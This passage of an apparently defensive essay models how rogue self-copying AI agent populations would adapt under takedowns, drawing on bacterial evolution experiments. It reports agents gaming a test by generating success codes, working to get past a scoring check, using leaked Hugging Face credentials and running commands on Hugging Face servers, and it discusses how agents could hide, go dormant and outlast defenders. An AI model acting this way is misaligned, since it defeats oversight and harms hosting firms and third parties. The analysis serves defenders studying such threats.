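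Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the secret codes that would count as proof of success. One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to that coordinator. METR judged that the group reached several milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

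The attack shows most clearly how quickly the agents shared what they found. On the morning of July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them. Early the next day, the same agent discovered that a malicious dataset could make a Hugging Face server return unrelated data. After another agent reproduced the trick and posted it, hundreds stopped what they were doing and joined in. That afternoon, one of them was running its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Of the 533 agents active on the board in this period, more than 90% quickly joined the attack.

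For comparison, a variant with a 10% advantage would need about 125 generations of copying and dying to spread through a population of that size. The discovery on the board spread in less than a day without any agent reproducing. The logarithmic slowdown in large populations would hardly apply to agents that share discoveries this well.

These agents weren't a rogue population in the sense used here, because OpenAI had started all of them and paid for their computing power, and they did not multiply. They worked on closely related problems, so one agent's discovery was useful to the rest. Rogue agents scattered across different hosts might have less to teach one another, and they would need a channel that defenders couldn't easily find or shut down. The board became much less active after many of the runs ended, including those of all the main coordinators METR identified.

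### When a test can give an agent away

A defender could reply that an agent can't run the most important tests in private. It can check offline whether a copy starts, or whether an attack works against its own copy of the target's software. But to find out how soon a hosting company will notice an odd pattern of payments, or what an investigator will do next, it has to make real attempts, each of which risks exposure.

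An agent could build a simulation of its defenders, but the simulation might be wrong. Lo and Zhao show that when agents search against a mistaken target, their measured performance keeps improving while their behaviour settles on the wrong answer, and they reach it faster the more they search.

Something like this happened on the message board, where the agents wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the secret codes. METR estimates that most of the board's activity in the day or so before the agents attacked Hugging Face was work on getting past this imagined check and others like it. They attacked largely to learn how the scoring worked.

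Population size can matter again when testing risks exposure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each real-world test has a 2% chance of finding a useful change and a 10% chance of getting the agent caught. An agent working alone has about a 15% chance of finding something before it is lost. Five agents that share their results have about a 56% chance that at least one succeeds, and for 50 agents success is nearly certain. On average, about five agents are lost for each useful change found, which would wipe out a population of five but not one of 50.

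Here a small population does adapt more slowly, because it has fewer agents to risk, but the benefit depends on detection. If defenders catch an agent in only 1% of tests, the lone agent's chance of success rises to about 66%. Defenders would have to notice failed attempts as well as count the agents that remain.

The agents on the board were willing to take such risks for the group. Some volunteered to crash their own target programs to see whether a modified version would load instead, although failure would almost certainly ruin their own task. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to run these experiments. Other agents set up automatic messages to report on the scoring after their own runs had ended, which shows that a group can lose an agent and still keep what it learned.

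### Is AI still domesticated?

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in the journal *PNAS* on what they call evolvable AI. According to the abstract reprinted by The Living Library, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which systems succeed and control their reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which success depends on an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that ecosystem scenarios reliably produce cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs.

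Part of the paper's evidence comes from Tierra, a digital world from more than 30 years ago in which self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, from The Brighter Side of News, recounts how parasites evolved there that saved effort by exploiting other programs, and how their hosts then evolved resistance. So blind variation can produce surprising results in software, at least in a world built for the purpose. But the paper does not predict that AI will depend on it. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design instead of waiting for random mutations.

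In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry objects that today's AI is still domesticated. The paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine presents it as a step towards open-ended evolution. Boudry replies that people chose the coding tests that decide which of its agents reproduce, and that none of the agents reproduce on their own in the wild. Boudry also argues that when anyone can download and modify a model, many people with different aims are breeding AI, as farmers once bred dogs and crops, and that this is still not blind selection. Boudry thinks a drive for dominance would have to come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

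Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeding can go wrong too, because breeders can judge complex AI only by its behaviour, and tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite the experiments by Pan and colleagues and by Air and colleagues as evidence that AI systems can already copy themselves, including by breaking into other machines. They accept that this ability did not come from evolution, but say it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. Because so much is at stake, they want regulation before the danger is obvious.

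In a further response, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry points out that breeders always worked from outward traits, long before anyone understood genetics, and argues that appeals to precaution ignore what would be lost by giving up a useful technology. Boudry still agrees with the other side that releasing self-replicating agents should be banned, that a release will probably happen at some point by accident or malice, and that the escaped agents will be very hard to eradicate. But Boudry does not expect a catastrophe, because defenders and computer viruses have adapted to each other for decades without either winning for good.

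Boudry is right about the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents succeed or fail by human standards. But the objection offers little reassurance about a rogue population, which no human breeder controls. Its agents could become harder to remove without having a drive for dominance. A better way of finding servers would be enough, and an agent might design one in an afternoon.

*The Selfish Machine*, an earlier paper by Boudry and Simon Friederich, argues that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent planning directs more of it. They had in mind human planners who would breed AI to be docile, whereas in a rogue population the AI agents themselves would be the planners.

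Rana and Singh, writing in the same journal in July 2026, ask how anyone would recognise a system that had begun to evolve. They want developers of powerful agents to record each version's prompts, memory, tools and adapters, and to issue signed versions that they can later revoke. Rogue agents would not keep such records. But if one escaped from a developer that did, investigators could compare the agents they seized with the original and see how many distinct changes had appeared, and how quickly, which they could not learn by counting active copies.

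## Population bottlenecks and the loss of rare variants

The earlier waiting times assume a constant number of agents, but takedowns come in bursts. A hosting company might close thousands of accounts in a day, and the surviving agents would then copy themselves onto whatever machines they could find. Biologists call a sudden, temporary fall in numbers a bottleneck. They know a lot about its effects because laboratory bacteria go through one every time a researcher moves a small sample into fresh food.

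The simplest case is a cut that strikes at random, so that an agent's traits make no difference to its chance of surviving. (Cuts that spare some types have quite different effects.)

### What a random cut removes

Suppose a fraction $D$ of the agents survives a cut, and each agent's fate is independent of the others'. A variant with $k$ copies disappears only if the cut removes all of them, which has probability

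$$(1-D)^k$$

| Copies of the variant | Chance of loss if 90% of agents go | If 99% go | If 99.9% go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 0.004% | 37% |

Randomly removing most of a population eliminates most rare variants but leaves the common ones. If 99% of a population of 100,000 agents is removed at random, a useful change that only one agent has will very probably be lost, but one that has already spread to 1% of the agents will almost certainly survive.

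A random cut doesn't make the average agent any worse at surviving. If a population of 100,000 agents is cut at random to 1,000, a variant carried by only one agent has a 1% chance of surviving. If it does survive, its share of the population rises from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. This hundredfold gain offsets the risk of loss, so on average the variant is as common after the cut as before. The cut does add uncertainty about which variants the population will have.

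What counts as a copy is less clear for AI agents than for bacteria. If a takedown removes whole servers, ten copies on one server survive or disappear together, so they count as one for this calculation. An AI variant can also be restored from an online backup after its last running copy is gone, whereas a lost bacterial variant returns only if the same mutation happens again.

### How long numbers stay low

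If agents can double their number every hour, a population of 100,000 can recover from a single 99% cut in 6.6 doublings, or less than seven hours. The cut removes most of the population's rare variants, but the recovery requires 99,000 new copies. If one copy in 100,000 carries a useful change, as in the earlier examples, the regrowth produces about one new beneficial variant.

If defenders cut again every time the population recovers, the losses add up. Geneticists summarise the effect as an effective population size, the size of an idealised constant population that would lose variants by chance at the same rate. The strength of chance in each generation is proportional to $1/N$, so the effective size over $T$ generations is roughly the harmonic mean of the sizes:

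$$N_e = \frac{T}{1/N_1 + 1/N_2 + \dots + 1/N_T}$$

Effective population size is an average in which the smallest numbers count most. If a population doubles from 1,000 to 64,000 over seven generations and is then cut back to 1,000, its ordinary average size is about 18,000, but its effective size is about 3,500. In *Heterogeneous Adaptive Trajectories of Small Populations on Complex Fitness Landscapes* (2008), Rozen, Habets and colleagues moved 50,000 bacteria a day into fresh food and let them multiply a thousandfold. They put the effective size at 500,000, ten times the low point and a hundredth of the peak.

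The effective size stays near the low point only if the next cut comes soon after the population recovers. If defenders remove 99% of 100,000 agents once a month and the agents recover within seven hours, the population spends nearly all its time at its peak, so its effective size is about 80,000 and the takedowns would barely slow adaptation.

Steady suppression, in which defenders remove agents as fast as new ones appear, prevents the rebound. A population held at 1,000 has an effective size of about 1,000, less than a third that of a population that repeatedly swings between 1,000 and 64,000.

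The same average also determines how often useful variants succeed. In the model of Delaney, Letten and Engelstädter (2023), in *Frequent, infinitesimal bottlenecks maximize the rate of microbial adaptation*, a population grows exponentially to a peak of $N$, a random cut leaves a fraction $D$, and the cycle repeats. Variants that will last arise at a rate proportional to

$$\frac{N\ln(1/D)}{1/D-1}$$

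which is the harmonic mean of the population's size over one cycle. Compared with constant light trimming at the peak, 90% cuts lower the rate to 26%, 99% cuts to about 5%, and 99.9% cuts to 0.7%.

Delaney and colleagues recommend constant light trimming to speed up laboratory evolution. Defenders want to slow adaptation, but this recommendation doesn't count against steady suppression, because the comparison assumes the same peak population size throughout. Constant trimming allows fast adaptation at 100,000 agents but not at 1,000.

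### Which new variants outlast the next cut

A variant that arises between cuts has to make enough copies of itself to survive the next one. *The probability that beneficial mutations are lost in populations with periodic bottlenecks* (Wahl and Gerrish, 2001) derives the chance that such a variant eventually dies out when cuts come at regular intervals. A later formula from Delaney and colleagues shows how much this chance depends on timing. This table applies that formula to a population that cycles between 1,000 and 100,000, and to a variant that copies itself 10% faster than its parent.

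| Population when the variant arises | Chance that its lineage lasts |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (just after a cut) | 37% |
| 10,000 | 4.5% |
| 100,000 (just before a cut) | 0.4% |

A variant that arises just after a cut grows to an average of about 160 copies by the next cut, and about 1.6 of those survive it on average. A variant that arises at the end of the cycle has only one copy when the cut comes. But more variants arise late in the cycle, because a larger population makes more copies, and the two effects nearly cancel. Wahl, Gerrish and Saika-Voivod found in 2002 that the variants that last come about equally from every stage of regrowth, and simulations by Delaney and colleagues show the same pattern.

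The 37% is about twice the chance for a variant with a 10% advantage in a population of constant size. The chance is higher because almost every new individual survives to reproduce while a population is regrowing, as Wahl explains in *Three surprising predictions from modeling evolution experiments*. But only about 2% of such variants last over the whole cycle.

Because regrowth helps new variants, cuts can sometimes speed up adaptation. In the 2002 model, the number of lasting variants per cut was highest when each cut left about 13.5% of the population. In the revised model, the best fraction for producing lasting variants is about 20% if the time between cuts is fixed. This would matter to a defender who makes one cut a day against agents that refill every available machine in between, because those agents can add copies only after a cut frees machines. In the revised model, removing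 80% of the copies each day produces about a third more lasting variants than removing 50%, and three times as many as removing 99%.

Defenders could also try to cut the population before new variants build up. *Bottlenecks can constrain and channel evolutionary paths* (Gamblin, Gandon and colleagues, 2023) models a population with common variants of small benefit and rare variants of large benefit. If the population is small enough both at its peak and after each cut, neither kind survives the cuts, even if it arises again in every cycle. A variant typically survives if its number of copies at the time of the cut, multiplied by the fraction of the population that survives, is well above one. This rule is exact only for infinitely large populations. In a real population, a variant will eventually survive by chance, so repeated cuts would delay adaptation without preventing it.

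Rapid cuts of moderate depth are less effective at slowing adaptation when beneficial variants are common. In *Effects of periodic bottlenecks on the dynamics of adaptive evolution*, Izutsu, Lake and colleagues (2024) simulated bacteria that go through one bottleneck a day. When beneficial variants were very rare, populations adapted fastest if cut to an eighth of their size, close to the 2002 prediction. Even then, most had gained no lasting variant after 1,500 days. With the much higher rate of beneficial variants estimated for *E. coli*, populations adapted fastest if cut to a hundredth.

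The same team then ran the experiment with 48 populations of *E. coli* for 150 days, cutting them every day to a half, an eighth, a hundredth or a thousandth. Izutsu and colleagues report that the populations cut to a hundredth or a thousandth adapted sooner and further than those cut to an eighth. Deeper cuts removed more variants, but when many useful variants compete, most of them fail anyway. Deeper cuts also gave the survivors more room to multiply. The populations cut to a hundredth went through about 1,000 generations, compared with 450 for those cut to an eighth.

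These populations had 500 million cells at their peak and hundreds of thousands at their lowest point. At the estimated mutation rate, they produced roughly 850 beneficial variants a day. To match that, a rogue AI population would have to make about 85 million copies a day if one copy in 100,000 carries a useful change, or 85,000 if one in 100 does.

The bacteria cut to half each day had also adapted to the routine itself, which is awkward for any defender who cuts on a fixed schedule. Their fitness (their growth rate in direct competition with their ancestor) had risen by about 24% when tested under daily cuts to half, but by only about 6% when tested with cuts to a hundredth.

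### Bottlenecks combined with antibiotics

In most of these models, the worst that bacteria face is a periodic cut in their numbers. Rogue agents would also face defences between cuts, so experiments with antibiotics are a closer comparison.

Mahrt, Tietze and colleagues (2021), in *Bottleneck size and selection level reproducibly impact evolution of antibiotic resistance*, grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* for 16 rounds, or about 100 generations. They started each round with either 50,000 or 5 million cells and used the antibiotic gentamicin or ciprofloxacin at a dose that inhibited growth by 20% or 80%. They grew eight populations for each combination of starting size, antibiotic and dose.

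The tighter bottleneck delayed the spread of new variants under both drugs. It also made the outcome less predictable, because replicate populations ended up with different variants. At the high dose, it reduced how much resistance evolved, and seven of the eight populations on high-dose ciprofloxacin died out.

Under the low dose, however, the populations with the tighter bottleneck ended up more resistant than the larger ones. Mahrt and colleagues think the weak drug let the smaller populations regrow quickly, so new variants soon became common enough to survive the next transfer. In the larger populations on gentamicin, a less resistant variant took over because it grew better at that dose. The high dose slowed regrowth, so populations that were small after a transfer stayed small for longer. The equivalent against rogue agents would be a takedown followed by measures that keep the survivors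 from finding new machines.

Windels, Fox and colleagues (2021) used much smaller numbers of cells in *Population Bottlenecks Strongly Affect the Evolutionary Dynamics of Antibiotic Persistence*. They studied persistence, in which a few cells enter a temporary state that lets them survive an antibiotic dose that kills the rest. Each day for 18 days, they treated *E. coli* with a strong antibiotic and then carried over between a tenth and a five-hundredth of the culture, which on the first day contained between about 3,000 and 60 living cells. They tested 40 populations at each dilution.

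Tighter bottlenecks slowed adaptation, reduced the final share of persisters, and increased variation between populations. Most populations at the tightest bottleneck died out, compared with about a quarter of the others. But in the populations that survived, even at the tightest bottleneck, the share of persisters still rose 10-fold to 1,000-fold.

Windels and colleagues also tested what happens to variants that exist before the cuts begin. They put a mixture of 4,128 types of *E. coli*, each with a different gene disabled, through two rounds of treatment. Tighter bottlenecks left fewer types and made the outcome depend more on chance. When the cuts left a tenth or a fiftieth of the culture, the same mutant did best in every replicate, but after tighter bottlenecks the most successful mutant varied between replicates.

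Bottlenecks also slowed adaptation in most other experiments, though sometimes only slightly. Vogwill, Phillips and colleagues (2016), in *Divergent evolution peaks under intermediate population bottlenecks during bacterial experimental evolution*, found that bottlenecks slowed adaptation in hundreds of populations of a related bacterium. Under the most intense bottlenecks, though, resistance still evolved mainly through variants with large benefits. In *The Properties of Adaptive Walks in Evolving Populations of Fungus*, 118 lineages reached an average fitness of 1.48 times their ancestor's with wide bottlenecks and 1.38 times with narrow ones. Bisschop, Blankers and colleagues (2022), in *Population bottleneck has only marginal effect on fitness evolution and its repeatability*, found that a bottleneck had little effect on adaptation in a worm with separate sexes.

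### When small populations adapt further

Small populations sometimes end up better adapted than large ones. Biologists explain this with a fitness landscape, a map in which height represents how well a combination of traits works. If every improvement leads towards a single peak, a large population reaches it first. If there are several peaks, a population can climb a low one and get stuck, because every small change from there leaves it worse adapted.

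Rozen and colleagues tested this with *E. coli* over 500 generations, comparing 24 small populations with six large ones, about 50 times the size, in each of two kinds of food. With glucose as the only sugar, the large populations adapted faster. In a broth with many nutrients, the small populations were fitter on average. Of 12 small populations that the researchers tracked in the broth, three overtook even the fittest large one. Those three had been less fit than the other nine after 100 generations, which suggests that a slow start had led them to a higher fitness peak.

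*Evolutionary advantage of small populations on complex fitness landscapes* (Jain, Krug and Park, 2010) describes a minimal model with three possible changes. One gives a large immediate benefit but leads to a dead end, because adding either of the others then makes things worse. Starting with the smaller improvements leads to the best combination, which has all three changes. In a large population, the change with the large benefit arises early and nearly always takes over. A small population may get one of the smaller improvements first and avoid the dead end. In simulations, 19 of 20 populations of 10,000 took the path to the dead end, compared with 11 of 20 populations of 1,000.

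Luck helps small populations here by steering them away from a trap, without any harmful step. In the model, this advantage appears after about 2,000 generations and is gone after somewhat more than 100,000, because large populations eventually find the double change that gets them out. It also depends on the landscape. Across randomly generated landscapes, small populations were sometimes ahead, but large ones did better on average at every stage. *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes* examined eight landscapes based on experiments and found that larger populations generally climbed higher, although in two of them an intermediate size did notably well. Windels and colleagues looked in their own data for evidence that small populations reach higher peaks and found none.

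Rogue agents might well face a fitness landscape with many peaks. For example, a population could become very good at using one hosting company, but every first step towards independence from such companies might make it easier to catch. Agents that copy themselves quickly could also meet the time condition, since 2,000 generations take 12 weeks at one generation an hour, or five and a half years at one a day.

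However, Jain and colleagues find that the advantage appears only when the larger population is big enough that useful variants no longer arise one at a time. When they do arise one at a time, population size doesn't affect which path a population takes, and a smaller population only adapts more slowly. Under the earlier assumptions, a population of 100 would need about 5,000 generations for each step, so three steps would take over a year and a half even at one generation an hour. The population most likely to benefit would be one of several thousand agents that defenders had cut down from a much larger one.

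Very small populations can also advance through changes that are slightly harmful at first. In *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, LaBar and Adami (2016) studied self-copying computer programs in a digital world called Avida. They ran 100 populations at each of several sizes, from 10 to 10,000 programs, for 250,000 generations. The programs started with 15 instructions and could evolve to perform simple logical operations.

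The surviving populations of ten programs evolved a median of four new abilities, compared with none in populations between ten and 1,000 and one in populations of 1,000 or 10,000. In the smallest populations, slightly harmful extra instructions spread by chance, and later mutations made some of them useful. The largest populations also evolved longer programs, but mainly through rare insertions that helped immediately.

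This route was dangerous for the smallest populations. Mutational meltdown wiped out 47 of the 100 populations of ten, but only one population of 20 and none of 30 or more. When LaBar and Adami made deletions nine times as common as insertions, nearly all the populations of ten survived, but they lost their advantage.

Small populations may also evolve to be less vulnerable to harm from random genetic drift, as LaBar and Adami (2017) found in *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations*. A defender who keeps ten agents running under close control therefore shouldn't assume they will get steadily worse.

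The Avida route is a minor concern for most defenders because 250,000 generations would take over 28 years at one generation an hour. Agents that design their own changes are a more immediate problem. An agent that can test offline could try combining two changes that are each harmful alone and release only the finished version, so it would not need a small population or luck to get past the harmful step.

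## Survivors that were already adapted

Defenders remove the agents they can find, so traits that make agents hard to find become more common among the survivors. If copies inherit those traits, the population that grows back will be harder to find than the one before. A random cut, by contrast, would leave the population smaller but otherwise much the same. The case for keeping populations small assumes that cuts do not leave adapted survivors, and this may be its hardest premise to defend.

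### How a takedown changes the mix

Suppose 100 of 10,000 agents are hard to detect. A takedown that removes 99% of the ordinary agents and half of the hidden ones leaves 99 ordinary and 50 hidden agents, raising the hidden share from 1% to about 34%. Removing the same number of agents at random would leave only one or two hidden agents on average, so their share would stay near 1%. In about 22% of such random removals, no hidden agents would survive.

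Hidden agents are 50 times as likely as ordinary agents to survive this takedown (50% against 1%), so the takedown multiplies the ratio of hidden to ordinary agents by 50. A variant with a 10% advantage would need 41 generations to increase its ratio to other agents by the same factor.

Repeating the takedown makes things worse. In this table, both types of survivor grow at the same rate after each takedown until they total 10,000 again, and defenders then use the same method.

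| Takedown | Hidden share before | Agents removed | Hidden share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 98.5% | 34% |
| Second | 34% | 83% | 96% |
| Third | 96% | 52% | 99.9% |

Defenders could tell from the falling figures in the third column that the population had changed, but only if they had another way to count hidden agents. If they can count only the agents their takedown method detects, each takedown removes nearly every agent on their list.

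Malaria testing in Africa has run into this problem. Most rapid tests for falciparum malaria look for a protein called HRP2. These tests can miss a parasite that has lost the gene for HRP2, so the patient may go untreated and the parasite can spread. *Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia* reports a survey of 12,572 people along Ethiopia's borders with Eritrea, Sudan and South Sudan, which used laboratory methods alongside the rapid tests. The researchers estimated that HRP2 tests would miss 9.7% of falciparum cases because of the lost gene. One deletion had recently spread through every region they sampled, and they think testing and treatment drove the spread.

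The danger depends on whether copies inherit what kept the survivors hidden. Suppose an agent is hidden only because it happened to land on an unmonitored server, and each of its copies picks a new server with the same 1% chance of landing on one. After the first takedown in the table, the hidden share would fall from 34% to about 1.5% as the population grew back. If the agent instead recorded which hosting company it used and passed that on, its copies could choose the same company and be more likely to stay hidden.

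### Resistance that comes before the attack

In the early 1940s, biologists knew that a virus could kill almost every bacterium in a culture and still leave a few survivors whose descendants were also resistant. Some thought that contact with the virus had made those few cells resistant. Others thought that the cells were resistant before the virus was added, and that it only revealed them by killing the rest.

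Testing single cells could not settle this, because a cell that survives the virus has resistant offspring under either theory. Luria and Delbrück (1943) described an indirect test in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*. They started many separate cultures of *E. coli*, each from a few hundred cells or fewer, let the cells in each culture multiply to a very large number, and only then added the virus.

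If contact with the virus causes resistance, every cell has the same small chance of becoming resistant, so cultures of equal size should have similar numbers of survivors, with a variance about equal to the average. But if resistance arises by mutation while the culture is growing, the number of survivors depends on when the mutation happens. A mutation in the last generation leaves one or two resistant cells, while an early one leaves hundreds. Luria and Delbrück compared this to a slot machine, which usually pays little and occasionally pays a jackpot.

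In an experiment with 87 cultures, 29 had no resistant cells and 17 had exactly one, but four were "jackpots" with more than 200. The average was 28.6 and the variance was 6,431, more than 200 times as large. Repeated samples from a single culture had a variance about equal to the average or lower, so the counting method had not caused the differences. Most of the resistant cells must have belonged to families that were already resistant before the virus arrived.

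The same data show how a very rare change can become likely in a large population. If mutations occur at random, a culture has none with probability $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the average number of mutations per culture. A third of the cultures had no resistant cells, so $m$ was about 1.1. Each culture had about 240 million cells, which gives roughly three mutations to resistance per billion cell divisions.

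The result concerned one virus and one strain of bacteria, as Greenspan and Kukan (2024) point out in *Historical Highlight*, so it is not a general law about how resistance arises. About half of bacteria are now thought to have a CRISPR system, which can give them immunity after they meet a virus, but the strain that Luria and Delbrück used lacked a working one. AI agents are more like the bacteria with CRISPR, because they can also change their methods after a takedown. Defenders may therefore have to deal with agents that were already resistant before a takedown and agents that become resistant after it.

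Investigators could apply the test's logic to takedowns. If the same takedown hits 50 unconnected groups of agents of similar size and age, and nearly all the survivors are in two or three of them, the survivors probably share a trait that existed before the takedown. An even spread across the groups would suggest that the survivors were lucky or reacted during the takedown. The test would be less reliable than it is with bacteria, since a group could also survive because all its members used the same server, which the takedown missed.

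### A race between decline and rescue

A new defence may be strong enough that ordinary agents no longer replace their losses. The population then shrinks towards zero unless a variant that can still grow takes over. Biologists call such a takeover evolutionary rescue. In *Population Extinction and the Genetics of Adaptation*, Orr and Unckless (2008) calculated how likely rescue is when one inherited change is enough.

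In the model, ordinary agents decline by a fraction $r$ each generation, while a protected variant grows by a fraction $g$. A share $u$ of new copies carries the protective change. The population can be rescued in two ways.

The first is through new variants that arise during the decline. A population of $N$ that shrinks by a fraction $r$ each generation makes about $N + N(1-r) + N(1-r)^2 + \dots$ copies before it disappears, which adds up to $N/r$. It therefore produces about $Nu/r$ protected variants. Each of these lasts with a probability of about $2g$, the counterpart of Haldane's $2s$. The chance that at least one lasts is

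$$P_{\text{new}} = 1 - e^{-2Nug/r}$$

The second way a population can survive a new defence is through agents that are already protected when it arrives. Before then, protection is useless and may have a drawback, such as slower copying. If protected agents leave a fraction $c$ fewer copies than ordinary agents, selection keeps removing them while new ones keep arising, and their number settles at an average of about $Nu/c$. This number does not depend on the rate of decline, because these agents are present before the decline begins.

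With $N = 100{,}000$, $u = 0.000001$, $g = 0.1$ and $c = 0.01$, the population starts with about ten protected agents. If ordinary agents decline by 1% a generation, they produce about ten more protected agents as they die out, and the chance of rescue by these new variants is about 86%. If defenders halve the ordinary population every generation, it produces 0.2 more on average, and the chance falls to 4%. The faster decline doesn't change the chance that each of the ten existing protected agents founds a lasting lineage, so the chance of rescue by existing types stays at about 86%.

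That second 86% is too high, because it assumes that every population starts with exactly ten protected agents. The number would really vary as it did in Luria and Delbrück's cultures, with many populations having none and a few having dozens. Orr and Unckless allow for this with a second formula:

$$P_{\text{old}} = 1 - \left(\frac{g+c}{c}\right)^{-2Nu}$$

This gives 38%, which still does not depend on $r$. The next table uses the corrected figure.

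| Decline of ordinary agents per generation | Rescue by new variants | Rescue by existing types | Rescue by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86% | 38% | 92% |
| 10% | 18% | 38% | 49% |
| 50% | 4% | 38% | 40% |

A faster decline helps the defender in every row, but it reduces only the risk from variants that do not exist yet. Once the population is shrinking by more than about 4% a generation, variants that already exist are the larger threat. Going from a 10% decline to a 50% decline would presumably take far more effort, and it lowers the total risk by only nine percentage points.

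The calculation holds $g$ at 0.1, but reducing $g$ may be the better use of defenders' effort. If defenders learn how the survivors are escaping and cut their growth from 10% to 2% a generation, the risk from existing types falls from 38% to about 20%. If they cut growth below zero, this kind of rescue becomes impossible. But agents may have several ways to escape. If five separate changes would each protect an agent, and each has a 38% chance of rescuing the population, the chance that at least one does is 91%.

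*The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue* (Orr and Unckless, 2014) shows that rescue by existing types is more likely than rescue by new ones when the existing types' starting share of the population is greater than $u/r$. If that share is at its long-run average of $u/c$, existing types matter more whenever the disadvantage of protection, $c$, is smaller than the rate of decline, $r$. This simpler rule ignores variation in the starting number, so it puts the crossover in the example at 1% a generation instead of 4%.

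A defender could easily mistake the low point of a rescue for victory. A recovering population's size follows a U-shaped curve, as ordinary agents disappear and protected ones slowly replace them. In the example with a 50% decline, applying their method to a rescue by a single protected lineage gives a low point of about two dozen agents after 15 generations, nearly all of them protected. The population would return to 100,000 by about generation 104. At one generation an hour, it would seem almost gone within a day and would recover fully in less than five days.

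### When a small population is easier to finish

The chance of rescue depends on the number of protected agents, and their share of the population predicts it poorly. Under Orr and Unckless's formula, a population needs about $3/(2g)$ protected agents for a 95% chance of survival, where $g$ is the protected agents' growth rate per generation. If they grow by 10% a generation, it needs about 15.

This is a strong reason to keep populations small. The takedown that spares half of the hidden agents gives each one a 50% chance of surviving. If the survivors' numbers can grow by 10% a generation under the new defences, each survivor has about a 20% chance of founding a lasting lineage, so each hidden agent has about a 10% chance overall. If 1% of the agents are hidden, a population of 10,000 is almost certain to recover, a population of 1,000 has about a 65% chance, and a population of 100 has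 about a 10% chance. The takedown selects for hidden agents just as strongly in all three cases, but the smallest population usually has too few of them to recover.

Experiments with bacteria support the general pattern. *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient* found that larger populations were more likely to survive an otherwise lethal antibiotic, and that rescued populations followed the U-shaped curve.

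*Surviving environmental change* (Tanaka and Wahl, 2022) describes an exception. If chance has made a slightly harmful trait common in a very small population, and the trait later protects its carriers, nearly the whole population survives. In their model, extinction is therefore sometimes most likely at intermediate sizes, where selection is strong enough to keep the trait rare but the population is still too small to have many carriers. If the trait reduces fitness by 0.1%, selection has little effect on it below about 1,000 individuals.

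This is probably a minor concern for rogue agents, because the pattern takes a very long time to develop. The number of generations needed is about one over the mutation rate. In Tanaka and Wahl's main example that was 100,000 generations, or more than 11 years at one generation an hour. A takedown could produce the same outcome much sooner if it left only a few agents and they all happened to share a trait that would let them survive the next takedown. Defenders who have cut a population to a handful should check what the remaining agents have in common.

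### Lying low as a first step

An agent may survive a takedown even if it can't evade detection while active. It could stop all activity when other agents start disappearing, then resume a month later. Defenders could still find it then, but they might have stopped looking.

Bacteria do something similar. Many antibiotics kill only cells that are growing, so a cell that delays its growth can survive a dose that would otherwise kill it. Biologists call this tolerance, and they distinguish it from resistance, which lets a cell grow while the drug is present. (Persistence, as in the bottleneck experiments by Windels and colleagues, is tolerance in only some of the cells.)

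In *Antibiotic tolerance facilitates the evolution of resistance*, Levin-Reisman, Ronin and colleagues (2017) exposed *E. coli* to a high dose of the antibiotic ampicillin for a few hours each day and let the survivors regrow in between. After three or four days, most of the cells had become slow to start growing. Resistance appeared after 7 to 17 days, and 11 of the 14 cultures reached at least seven times the resistance of their ancestors.

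The researchers sequenced the first resistant lineages to become established, to check whether the order was a coincidence and tolerant and resistant cells had arisen in separate lineages. Each resistant lineage also carried a mutation linked to tolerance, and earlier samples showed that this mutation had come first. When the researchers reversed it, the delay in growth disappeared but the resistance remained.

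Levin-Reisman and colleagues give two reasons why tolerance evolved before resistance. First, tolerance arises more easily, because mutations in many genes can delay growth, while high resistance to ampicillin comes mostly from changes in one small stretch of DNA. Second, the first resistance mutations gave only partial protection. At the high dose, most of them would have died out in ordinary cells, but in tolerant cells they survived long enough to spread. The researchers calculated that without tolerance, resistance would have taken more than 100 days of treatment to become established.

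By analogy, an agent with a change that hides only some of its activity might not survive a month of intensive searching. If it also stays inactive for most of that month, it has a better chance of surviving and passing the change on to its copies. Nobody has tested whether AI agents would evolve to stay inactive before they evolve to hide reliably, and an agent that can plan might adopt both methods at once. But agents would probably discover how to stay inactive more easily than how to hide reliably while active.

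Even in bacteria, tolerance doesn't always lead to resistance. *Increased Expression of AbcA Efflux Pump Accelerated Resistance Development* found that a tolerant strain of *Staphylococcus aureus* became resistant sooner than an ordinary one. But *Long-term evolution of antibiotic tolerance in Pseudomonas aeruginosa lung infections*, which examined bacteria from patients over periods of up to 40 years, concluded that tolerance only sometimes leads to resistance, and that it is hard to predict when it will.

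*Bacterial Persistence Modulates the Speed, Magnitude, and Onset of Antibiotic Resistance Evolution* (Boccarella, Ruelens and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated populations in which 80% of cells could enter the protected state with populations in which only 0.005% could. The first group usually survived treatment but evolved only modest resistance, because so many ordinary cells also survived and competed with the resistant ones. The second group died out more often, but the populations that survived tended to become highly resistant.

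Their experiments with *E. coli* gave similar results. Under the more severe treatment, every surviving population with few protected cells had become very resistant. However, the researchers changed the share of protected cells by changing the amount of food, and this could have affected the outcome in other ways.

In the simulations, a high share of protected cells helped resistance more in small populations, where it prevented extinction, than in large ones. If rogue agents behave similarly, a defender should give dormant agents more attention once the population is small. Searching stored files and scheduled restarts for them would raise the chance of removing the whole population, but if the search failed, the remaining agents might be the hardest to remove.

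### Identical copies share their weaknesses

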